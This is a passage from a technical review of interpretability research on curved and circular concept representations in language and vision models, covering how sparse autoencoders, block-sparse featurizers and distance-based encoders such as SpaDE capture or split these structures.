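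The model does add using circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. One circle repeats every 10 numbers and represents the last digit of the sum. Others repeat every 2 or 5, but none of the main ones repeats every 7 or 12. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the network, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

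These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Moving "Monday" to the position of "Thursday" in an early layer changes which number goes into the addition, so it changes the answer even if the model never rotates anything. The experiment showed that the circle identifies the starting day, but not that the model calculates with the circle. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that add to a date or time, and they did not work out how the model converts the sum back into a day or month.

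### Circles from word statistics

If the model does not need the circle for addition, the circle must have another origin. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that the statistics of ordinary text are enough to produce one. They studied word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model that gives each word a single vector based only on which words occur near each other. Such a model in effect summarises a table with the entries

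$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance.

For two months, this value depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and February have about the same value as June and July. Each row of the table of months is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. Because nearby months occur together most often, the strongest waves are the slowest, with one cycle per year. Month number t then has the coordinates

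$$\left(a_1\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_1\sin\frac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_2\cos\frac{4\pi t}{12},\ a_2\sin\frac{4\pi t}{12},\ \dots\right),$$

where the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on get smaller. The first two coordinates form a circle. The later ones add ripples, which may be why the loops that Modell and colleagues plotted were not flat.

Karkada and colleagues removed all the month–month entries from a table based on Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. (They left out "May" because it has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and they carry enough information to order the months. The mathematical results apply to word embeddings, but the researchers found similar shapes in large language models.

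A word embedding contains only 12 vectors for the 12 months and does no arithmetic with them. A circular plot of these vectors is therefore not evidence that the values are continuous or that a calculation uses the circle.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) obtained the same circle from an autoencoder that compressed lists of the words in a passage. The autoencoder had to represent 10,000 words with 1,000 numbers, so it could not give each word a direction perpendicular to all the others. It saved space by giving related words related directions. In a simplified version with 12 features, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed pairs with opposite directions, and with 12, each feature had its own perpendicular direction. The correlations in the data were the same throughout,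 so the circle depended on the number of dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of features that can look the same in a plot. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "March", and 12 such features, one for each month, can form a circle because of correlations in the data. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as the sine of an angle, that the network can use in a calculation. They also trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as the days of the week do. In that network, the circle consisted of value-coding features. The network was still 94% accurate when they removed everything except the circle from its representation of the numbers, but only 3% accurate when they removed the circle.

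Gupta and colleagues found separate states, and Feucht and colleagues found decimal addition. Both findings suggest that the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B consists of presence-coding features. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing models of different sizes, as Prieto and colleagues did with their autoencoder.

### What the curve adds

A list of seven unrelated directions would leave out the order of the days, which is unlikely to be an accident. In every ring that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, counting clockwise and anticlockwise versions as the same.

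The arcs have no such support, because the spline passes through the seven averages whatever the model does between them. Modell and colleagues propose that the values of a concept correspond one-to-one with points in the representation, so a concept with seven separate values gives seven points and a continuous cycle gives a closed loop. Fitting a loop to the weekdays therefore assumes that the concept is continuous.

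The weekday ring therefore shows that replacing a simple form of description with a richer one risks adding values the model does not use. A continuous curve can express the cyclic order of the days, which a single direction cannot, and it keeps together a shape that SAEs tend to break up. But it also contains a point for "a quarter of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday", and there is no evidence that Llama uses such a value. Seven points in a plane describe the order without adding anything between the days. A continuous curve would be justified if ordinary inputs produced activations between the known points, and if moving the activations there, early enough for later layers to respond, changed the model's behaviour in the way expected for an intermediate value.

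## Curved concepts in a dictionary of straight directions

Temperature and the slope of a line vary continuously, so a curve suits them better than it suits the days of the week. An SAE can only add up straight directions. It can reconstruct a curve accurately, but usually by dividing it among many latents, none of which represents the whole concept.

### Rebuilding a circle

Suppose that the activations for a concept form a circle of radius 1 around zero. An SAE has n directions, evenly spaced around the circle, and can use only one at a time. If the nearest direction is at an angle φ from a point, the best approximation is a step of length cos φ along that direction, which leaves an error of sin φ. The worst points lie halfway between two directions, so the largest error is

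$$\sin\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

With seven directions, the error can be as large as 0.43. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 63 directions, and each latent is then active on an arc of less than six degrees.

If two latents can be active at once, three directions at 120 degrees to each other are enough. Every point on the circle lies on one of the directions or between two of them, and adding suitable positive amounts of those two gives the point exactly. Each latent is now active on two thirds of the circle. One value alone does not fix the position, but two together do, as with map coordinates. (A standard encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum and cannot produce exactly these values. It can do so with four directions, up, down, left and right, again with at most two active.)

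The best kind of dictionary therefore depends on how many latents can be active at once. If only one can be active, every extra latent reduces the error, so the best dictionary is a large set of local detectors. If two can be active, a small shared coordinate system already has zero error.

Many SAEs use a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit, and the penalty favours local detectors even when the reconstruction is perfect. If the two nearest directions reconstruct each point, the average sum of their values is 1.65 with three directions, 1.07 with seven and almost exactly 1 with 63.

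### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, extends this idea to activations that contain several concepts at once. It treats an activation as a sum of points on manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

S is the small set of concepts present in the input, and m_i is the point on concept i's manifold that corresponds to the concept's current value. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the sum expresses the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the sum as a working assumption and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly.

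Each manifold lies in a flat subspace with some number of dimensions, k. A circle has k = 2 and a helix has k = 3, although one number is enough to give a position along either. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group S* of at most k latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error ε:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

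Here z_i is the value of latent i and D_i is its direction. The same group must work for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under three conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly the manifold's subspace. All pairs of directions in the dictionary must be nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −1/(2k − 1) and 1/(2k − 1). These bounds are ±1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and ±1/5 for a helix (k = 3). The reconstruction error on the manifold must also be small.

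The proof assumes an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time and can give them negative values. The latents of a standard SAE are never negative, so two of them cannot cover a circle around zero. Adding a third direction in the same plane breaks the second condition, because among any three directions in a plane, two have a cosine similarity of at least 1/2 or at most −1/2. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what a good dictionary would look like than to what training produces.

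An SAE can fail to capture a manifold in two ways. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and is rarely active with the others, as with the 63 directions. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group of latents captures the whole manifold.

### From artificial shapes to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on 48 artificial manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs had 512 latents and kept between 3 and 25 active. For each manifold, the researchers chose as many latents as its subspace has dimensions and measured how well those latents alone could reconstruct it.

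The score was highest with about four active latents. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer were active, and each point activated many redundant latents when more were. Even the best setting could not capture everything, because four active latents span only four dimensions, while four of these manifolds together span about ten on average.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. To study concepts such as temperature, age and year, they used sentences that differed only in the value, such as "They are 40 years old." If the SAEs had captured these concepts, a few latents would have been enough to reconstruct each one. On average, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents far exceeded the number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution.

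The years form a helix in Llama's activations. Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, and other latents for the decade. The labels "ends in 9" and "the 1980s" are both accurate and easy to understand. But if these were the only latents, 1989 and 1990 would share none, although they are adjacent on the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, gives a similar example for temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other, but a reader couldn't tell from either label that both belong to one scale.

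All the SAEs in the main analysis explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. As with the 63 directions on the circle, this accuracy shows that an SAE has kept the information about a concept, but not that it has found the concept.

Comparing the SAEs with each other supports this. Their individual directions matched poorly, but on activations from a single manifold, the SAEs represented positions in very similar ways. This fits Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that separate training runs may divide the same curve in different ways.

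Dilution and shattering matter more for some concepts than for others. If only seven points on the weekday ring are meaningful, giving each day its own latent loses only the order of the days. Splitting temperature into separate latents also loses the order, and it divides a continuous scale into an arbitrary number of categories.

### Regrouping the latents

If the dictionary contains all the pieces of a manifold, it may be possible to reassemble them after training. Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months by grouping latents with similar directions. Grouping by similarity can miss latents that belong together. Latents on opposite sides of the circle in the 63-direction example point in opposite directions. The coordinates of a well-captured manifold may also be perpendicular.

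Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active at the same time. For each input, they set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern s of active and inactive latents a probability p(s):

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j after taking all the others into account. For example, latents for snow and heating bills may often be active together only because both tend to be active with a latent for winter. The coupling between snow and heating bills can then be near zero, because their couplings to winter account for the pattern.

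Latents with positive couplings tend to be active together, as in compact capture, while latents with negative couplings exclude each other, as in shattering. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign and then checks whether the values in each group vary along only a few dimensions.

In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, also worked well. On one of the Llama SAEs, the full method recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold the researchers had not been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific texts.

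Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings, and the groups can be no better than the latents the SAE provides. Dilution also mixes positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder to separate, so the method is least reliable in the situation the researchers found in Llama.

Independent results are also mixed. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports little success with regrouping on SAEs for vision models, even when analysing couplings of this kind. On artificial data, two other regrouping methods raised an SAE's recovery score from 0.36 to 0.60 and 0.65 (a perfect score is 1). When some concepts tended to occur together, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, because the methods could group separate concepts as parts of one manifold.

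### How many latents a curve can use up

A curve that takes up many latents may also leave too few for other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with probability p_i, and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains when it has n_i latents, the best division minimises

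$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i).$$

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, but for a curved feature, each additional latent can reduce the loss a little further. If the curved feature is common, an additional latent for it may reduce the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

To find out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

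$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would represent only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to represent the curve.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 in small SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. Scaling laws for language models suggest an α between 0.07 and 0.34, if feature frequencies determine those laws. This would put real SAEs in the harmful range, but they call the estimate highly speculative. They also infer an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents are active. That inference does not follow from their formula, which sets the measured slope equal to −(1 + α) and would make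 α negative.

Hollow spheres are also a special case, because every point is equally far from the centre. If a feature can be present more or less strongly, the distance varies. In experiments with varying distances, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. For a circle, these latents point up, down, left and right.

The form of the encoder may explain this. A latent covers a small arc by being active only when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so the width of the arc changes with distance from the origin. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent would be active within 26 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1, within 63 degrees at a distance of 2, and never at a distance of 0.5. Michaud and colleagues tested only SAEs that use thresholds. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, so the latent with the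 closest direction can be active at any distance. This argument therefore does not rule out shattering in TopK SAEs.

If thousands of latents covered one simple curve, many of them would have nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs. In one SAE, 10 to 100 latents had a very close neighbour that was never active. Many of the active latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1, where they might be duplicates. Dilution in Llama shows that curved concepts use more latents than they have dimensions, but not how much of the dictionary they occupy.

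*The Geometric Wall* argues that SAE reconstruction errors differ sharply between layers because the layers' activations differ in curvature and number of dimensions.

### Blocks of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) propose block-sparse featurizers, in which the sparsity limit counts blocks of several directions instead of single directions. In two of the three versions, the model calculates the overall size of each block's values, keeps the k largest blocks and sets the rest to zero. The values in an active block can vary freely and can be negative, so one block with two directions can represent the whole circle exactly. That block counts only once toward the limit, even when both directions are used.

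Grouping latents into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to record which ones are active. Choosing 24 of 12,288 separate latents takes about 247 bits. If the same latents form 4,096 blocks of three, choosing eight blocks takes only about 81 bits. Fel and colleagues regard the many local detectors in ordinary SAEs as the expected result of a sparsity measure that counts every direction separately.

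They tested the idea on artificial data with 128 features, half straight and half curved, with four features present at a time. The score is the share of a feature's variation that the best-matching block reproduces. For the SAE, the score uses as many latents as the feature has dimensions.

| Method | Original score | Score after changes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
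| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | |
| Best possible | 0.99 | |

SMixAE also works with groups of values, and it improved when Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and changed how it selects groups. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies a mixture of factor analysers to language models. This method divides activation space into regions and describes each with a few directions. It assumes that each activation belongs to one region, so it cannot properly represent a sentence about a cold morning in 1987, which combines a temperature and a year. In the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, the original one-region version explained only about 55% of the variation in Llama's activations. Adding up several regions largely fixed the problem of combined concepts in the test.

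The artificial data satisfies the assumptions behind block-sparse featurizers, so the comparison favours them. Their results on InceptionV1 are more informative. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that each respond to curved lines at certain orientations, and SAE latents had divided the orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active at every orientation. Its values trace a loop as a curved line turns through 360 degrees, along with smaller loops that repeat every 180 and 120 degrees. Some of the neurons found earlier respond equally to a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This had looked like a separate peculiarity, but it fits into the same structure.

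In DINOv3, a newer vision model, one block follows the brightness of sunlight on an object and another follows the size of its shadow. In test renders of twelve objects with the sun in different positions, each block responded to the light in a similar way whatever the object was.

### Blocks that split

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested block-sparse featurizers on artificial data of the same kind and got an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary SAE. Unlike regrouping, the method kept its score when concepts tended to occur together. Fel and colleagues reported a higher score, which was the best of many settings.

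Even with blocks, some manifolds were split. Two blocks nearly always shared a split manifold, each covering different directions of its subspace. Changing the number of blocks did not help. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature was split. Each feature fit in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the design can represent all of them and the problem lies in training.

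Jerpelea and Ananthram do not fully understand the cause, but they found a partial remedy. When two blocks overlap too much, they let only the stronger one be active, which forces it to represent the whole feature. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. But they used the ordinary selection rule on real vision models, and there most features were still spread over several blocks.

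*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) addresses the same problem by linking groups to marked regions of images during training. People must mark the objects in advance, whereas an ordinary SAE needs no labels.

### Reading a curved unit

Blocks also take more work to read than latents. A reader can interpret a block's size like the value of a latent, but the individual values inside the block have no fixed meaning, because rotating its directions and values together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore find the main directions in which a block's output varies and colour the image by position along them. The reader has to work out from the colours what changes across the block.

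In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) keep one value per latent but calculate it from products of weighted sums. For the circle, the latent x² + y² equals 1 at every point, so a single latent can detect the whole concept, but it doesn't give the position on the circle. They report better reconstruction in language models. They also found that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recovered the same subspace, even though their dictionaries differed.

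Blocks may be less suitable for language. The clearest evidence for them comes from vision models and artificial data, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that blocks also describe the activations of robot-control models better than SAEs do, including features for a task's progress. But Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language or video would again assume the wrong structure, for instance where concepts are hierarchical or change over time. Blocks may therefore not solve the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in a language model.

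## Concepts that differ in strength or in number of dimensions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, two points in the same direction from zero represent the same feature at different strengths. However, a network can also store a separate fact in the distance from zero, which a list of directions leaves out. Concepts also differ in how many dimensions they occupy, but some SAEs use the same number of latents for every input.

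### Storing a sequence in layers

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks that use distance in this way. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and store what they have read in a single list of numbers, the state. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. At each step, the state h changes according to

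$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,u_t.$$

Here u_t is a proposed new state, calculated from the current symbol and the old state. For each entry of the state, the gate z_t contains a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the proposal enters the new state. While the network repeats the sequence, each symbol it produces becomes its next input.

One solution is to give each position in the sequence its own directions. But 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to keep apart in a state of 48 or 64 numbers. In the small GRUs, all the gates closed gradually and together during the input, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation.

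They illustrate it with a simplified model in which a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and each position has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. If a and b are the directions for the symbols A and B, the state after the sequence A, B, A is

$$a + 0.4b + 0.16a = 1.16a + 0.4b.$$

The model outputs A first because a has the largest coefficient. It then subtracts a, which leaves 0.16a + 0.4b, so the next output is B. Subtracting 0.4b leaves 0.16a, so the last output is A. This works with any factor below 0.5, because all later symbols together then contribute less than the current one.

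A linear probe can read the first symbol from this state, because the coefficient of a is at least 1 if the sequence starts with A and at most 0.67 otherwise. But no weighted sum with a threshold can detect whether the third symbol is A. The sum would have to weight a more heavily than b to give AAA a higher total than BBB, but b more heavily than a to give BBA a higher total than AAB, since the first two symbols contribute much more than the third.

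An SAE with one latent per symbol could reconstruct these states perfectly, and the labels "A" and "B" would be correct. But only the exact values, such as 1.16 and 0.4, would encode the order of the symbols, so a reader who looked only at which latents were active would miss the order.

### Changing one stored symbol

To find out how the trained GRUs store the sequence, Csordás and colleagues tried to change symbols in the final state and checked whether the network then repeated the changed sequence. They compared three kinds of edit:

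- The first assumes that each position has its own directions. It rotates the state, assigns each of the new dimensions to at most one position, and copies the dimensions for the chosen positions from another sequence.
- The second does the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols.
- The third assumes an onion. It subtracts the old symbol's direction and adds the new one's, both multiplied by a scale that depends on the position.

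The table shows how often each edit worked, in percent.

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because its edit changed about half of the positions at once. The edit for pairs, like the onion edit, changed only one symbol at a time, and it still failed in the two smallest networks. Without the exponential scaling by position, the onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time.

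The method for finding linear directions can work in small networks when such directions exist. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training GRUs that did not receive their own output as input and so could not peel off one symbol at a time. In these networks, with a state of 64 numbers, the edit for pairs succeeded 95% of the time and the onion edit only 41%.

The success of the onion edit is weaker evidence on its own, because the edit also works in the largest networks, which have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the gates in those networks also close in order, so scaling by position can imitate the gates' effect.

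Probes gave similar results. In the 64-number GRUs, a linear probe that read the whole sequence at once was right 1% of the time, and a small neural network was right 4% of the time. A probe that removed one symbol after another was right 97% of the time.

### Onions outside small recurrent networks

These results are a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis if it is meant to cover every feature. They don't show that language models contain onion representations, because the networks were small and trained on one artificial task, and the scheme only suits sequences read back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models might also benefit from such compression, because they have far more features than dimensions, but did not test this.

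*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists onion representations only for GRUs. The closest result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, comes from *Order by Scale*, which found that a small attention-only transformer stored ordered information in the relative sizes of the vectors it added together. Searching for this mechanism in language models remains future work.

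*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a more limited role for magnitude in transformers that use LayerNorm, a common way of rescaling activations. Direction mainly affected which words the model attended to, while magnitude affected how strongly it processed them. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis that may not apply to models with RMSNorm, the rescaling method used in the Llama models.

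### Half-spaces and wedges

Even without an onion, activations for different concepts can lie at different distances from zero. Hindupur and colleagues studied how the concepts that a single latent can isolate depend on the shape of the region in which it is active.

A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. JumpReLU, which sets small values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, also gives a half-space. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active when its weighted sum is among the k largest. If all the activations double, so do all the weighted sums, and their ranking stays the same. The latent's region therefore consists of wedges that start at the centre and extend outward without limit. These wedges can separate directions but not distances. (This assumes, as Hindupur and colleagues do, that the latents have no individual offsets. With offsets, the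 ranking can change with distance.)

The test of these shapes used six equally large clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from it. If one of the near clusters is at (1, 0), its two far neighbours are at (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6), and the third far cluster is at (−3, 0). The far clusters form a triangle with the near ones inside it.

A straight line can cut off a corner of the triangle, so a half-space can isolate a far cluster. But any half-space that contains a near cluster must also contain at least one far cluster. The best ReLU latent for a near cluster therefore covers that cluster and one far cluster. It activates on every point in the near cluster, but half of the points that activate it belong to the far cluster, which gives an F1 score of about 0.67.

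In the experiment, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. A latent scores 0.5 if it covers the right cluster and two others. The geometry therefore explains why these latents could not reach 1 on the near cluster, but not the full size of the gap.

Two ReLU latents together could isolate the near cluster at (1, 0). One would cover this cluster and its upper neighbour, and the other would cover this cluster and its lower neighbour, so only this cluster would activate both. Zhang and colleagues, whose geometric results predict this, measured the effect on a similar arrangement of eight clusters. For a surrounded cluster, F1 rose from 0.41 with the best single ReLU latent to 0.89 when seven latents all had to be active.

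In the plane with six clusters, TopK's latents scored about equally on near and far clusters, and not especially well on either, even though TopK should do well when each cluster lies in its own direction. The TopK SAEs that Hindupur and colleagues trained all had a budget of at least four active latents. They found that TopK reduced its reconstruction error by using two latents as coordinate axes for all the data. This reconstructs a plane well, but the latents then don't correspond to clusters.

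### Clusters with different numbers of dimensions

TopK's fixed budget causes a different problem when some concepts have more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues created five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. Within a cluster, the points varied equally along each of its dimensions, and the total variation was about the same for all five clusters. The SAEs had 512 latents.

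TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when its budget was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The six-dimensional cluster needed a budget of eight, which was far too small for the cluster with 126 dimensions. A budget of 128 would suit the larger cluster, but it would also activate up to 128 latents on points in the six-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and at nearly all settings they explained 80% of the variation in nearly all the clusters.

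Each of the usual encoders therefore has a weakness. Half-spaces cannot isolate surrounded clusters, and TopK cannot adjust the number of active latents to the concept. A BatchTopK SAE partly avoids the second weakness because it fixes only the average number of active latents.

*From Directions to Regions* also gives every region in its mixture of factor analysers a centre and the same number of directions of variation. The researchers used a uniform number for simplicity and chose ten as a compromise between detail and the compute needed for training. Because the centres are locations, two regions can lie in the same direction from the origin at different distances. Moving the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards one of these centres usually steered the models better than using SAE latents did.

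### Distances instead of weighted sums

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both weaknesses. Each latent has a prototype, a point w_i in activation space, and its value depends on the squared distance from the input x to that point:

$$z_i = \max\left(0,\ \tau - \lambda\|x - w_i\|^2\right).$$

For each input, the encoder chooses τ so that the values add up to 1. This way of turning scores into values is called sparsemax. If λ is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 4, then τ is 0.7 and the latents are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If λ is 10 instead, only the latent with the nearest prototype is active.

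The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and each latent's region stays close to its prototype. A prototype at (1, 0) can isolate the near cluster there because the neighbouring clusters have closer prototypes. During training, a penalty on the distance between an input and its active prototypes keeps the prototypes near the data.

On two-dimensional data, SpaDE latents reached an F1 of 1 for both near and far clusters. In the dimension test, the number of active latents at one setting almost exactly matched each cluster's number of dimensions. These tests favour SpaDE because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for data with exactly these properties, so its results on trained networks matter more.

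One of those networks was a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English. The concepts were parts of speech, which formed clusters in the network's activations and differed in their number of dimensions. TopK again needed different budgets to reconstruct different parts of speech well. The best SpaDE latents reached an F1 score of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores that peaked at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. SpaDE kept a setting from the artificial clusters, whereas the other SAEs got the best result from a range of settings, so SpaDE's higher scores did not come from more careful tuning.

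The other network was DINOv2, a vision model, given images from ten classes. SpaDE had the latents with the highest F1 scores in every class, including scores of 1 for tench, English springer spaniels, French horns and petrol pumps. It also had latents for parts of objects, such as fish fins and dogs' ears.

SpaDE works only if distance separates the concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose. It can also divide a concept too finely. In two-dimensional data, its latents split one of the six clusters into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. If the sparsity setting is too strict, latents may represent special cases instead of the general concept.

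*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) also uses sparsemax to vary the number of active latents with the input, but as part of an attention mechanism.

### Concepts that overlap

As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, each input in all these tests belonged to only one of the concepts. Prototypes are less suitable when concepts occur together. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, and SpaDE has one prototype at u and another at v. If both concepts are present, the input is u + v, which is at squared distance 1 from each prototype, so both latents have the value 0.5. If neither is present, the input is zero, and the distances and values are the same. Two ReLU latents would distinguish these cases. A third prototype at u + v would also distinguish them, but its latent would represent the combination, like the "blue square" latent in large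 dictionaries.

Half-spaces can cope with overlap. Zhang and colleagues proved that ReLU latents which must all be active can approximate any convex concept as closely as one likes, even if it shares inputs with other concepts. The number of latents this takes can depend heavily on the concept's dimensions. For a smooth convex region with r dimensions, they show that m latents can reduce the error to a level proportional to

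$$m^{-2/(r-1)}.$$

Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven.

Zhang and colleagues also trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on 12 partly overlapping clusters. For each cluster, they found the latents that were active on all of its training points, then looked at the region where all of these latents were active. With about two active latents per input, 59% of the clusters in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs shared their region with another cluster. With about 64 active latents per input, roughly three quarters of the clusters had a region that contained no other whole cluster.

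In the remaining overlaps, the region for a cluster near the centre typically contained 92–95% of its neighbour further out, while the reverse figure was 70–73%. This is partly because a half-space that covers a near cluster tends to extend over more distant ones. Someone who read these regions as categories might conclude that the outer concept is a special case of the inner one, although the data contained no such hierarchy.

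Zhang and colleagues tested SAEs on real data, using ten image classes and five levels of star rating for reviews. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best ReLU result required several latents. In one ReLU SAE, for example, the F1 for tench rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five. But for 12 of the 15 concepts, the best result from either type of SAE came from a single TopK latent. Competition between latents can therefore produce useful regions even though TopK fixes the number of active latents.

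The match was much poorer for first letters in Gemma 2 2B, where the concepts are nested. In 36 SAEs, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of a letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents corresponded closely to their letter. The latent for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", as if its concept were "a B near the start". They chose latents for longer prefixes in the same way. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with S, so the region of the "st" latent should lie inside that of the S latent. The longer prefix's region lay strictly inside the shorter one's in only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs. In 39%, both prefixes had the same latent.

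Some of the failures in TopK SAEs occur because only a fixed number of latents, k, can be active at once. When the latent for a letter was inactive on a word that starts with that letter, its weighted sum was usually still positive, but k other latents had larger values.
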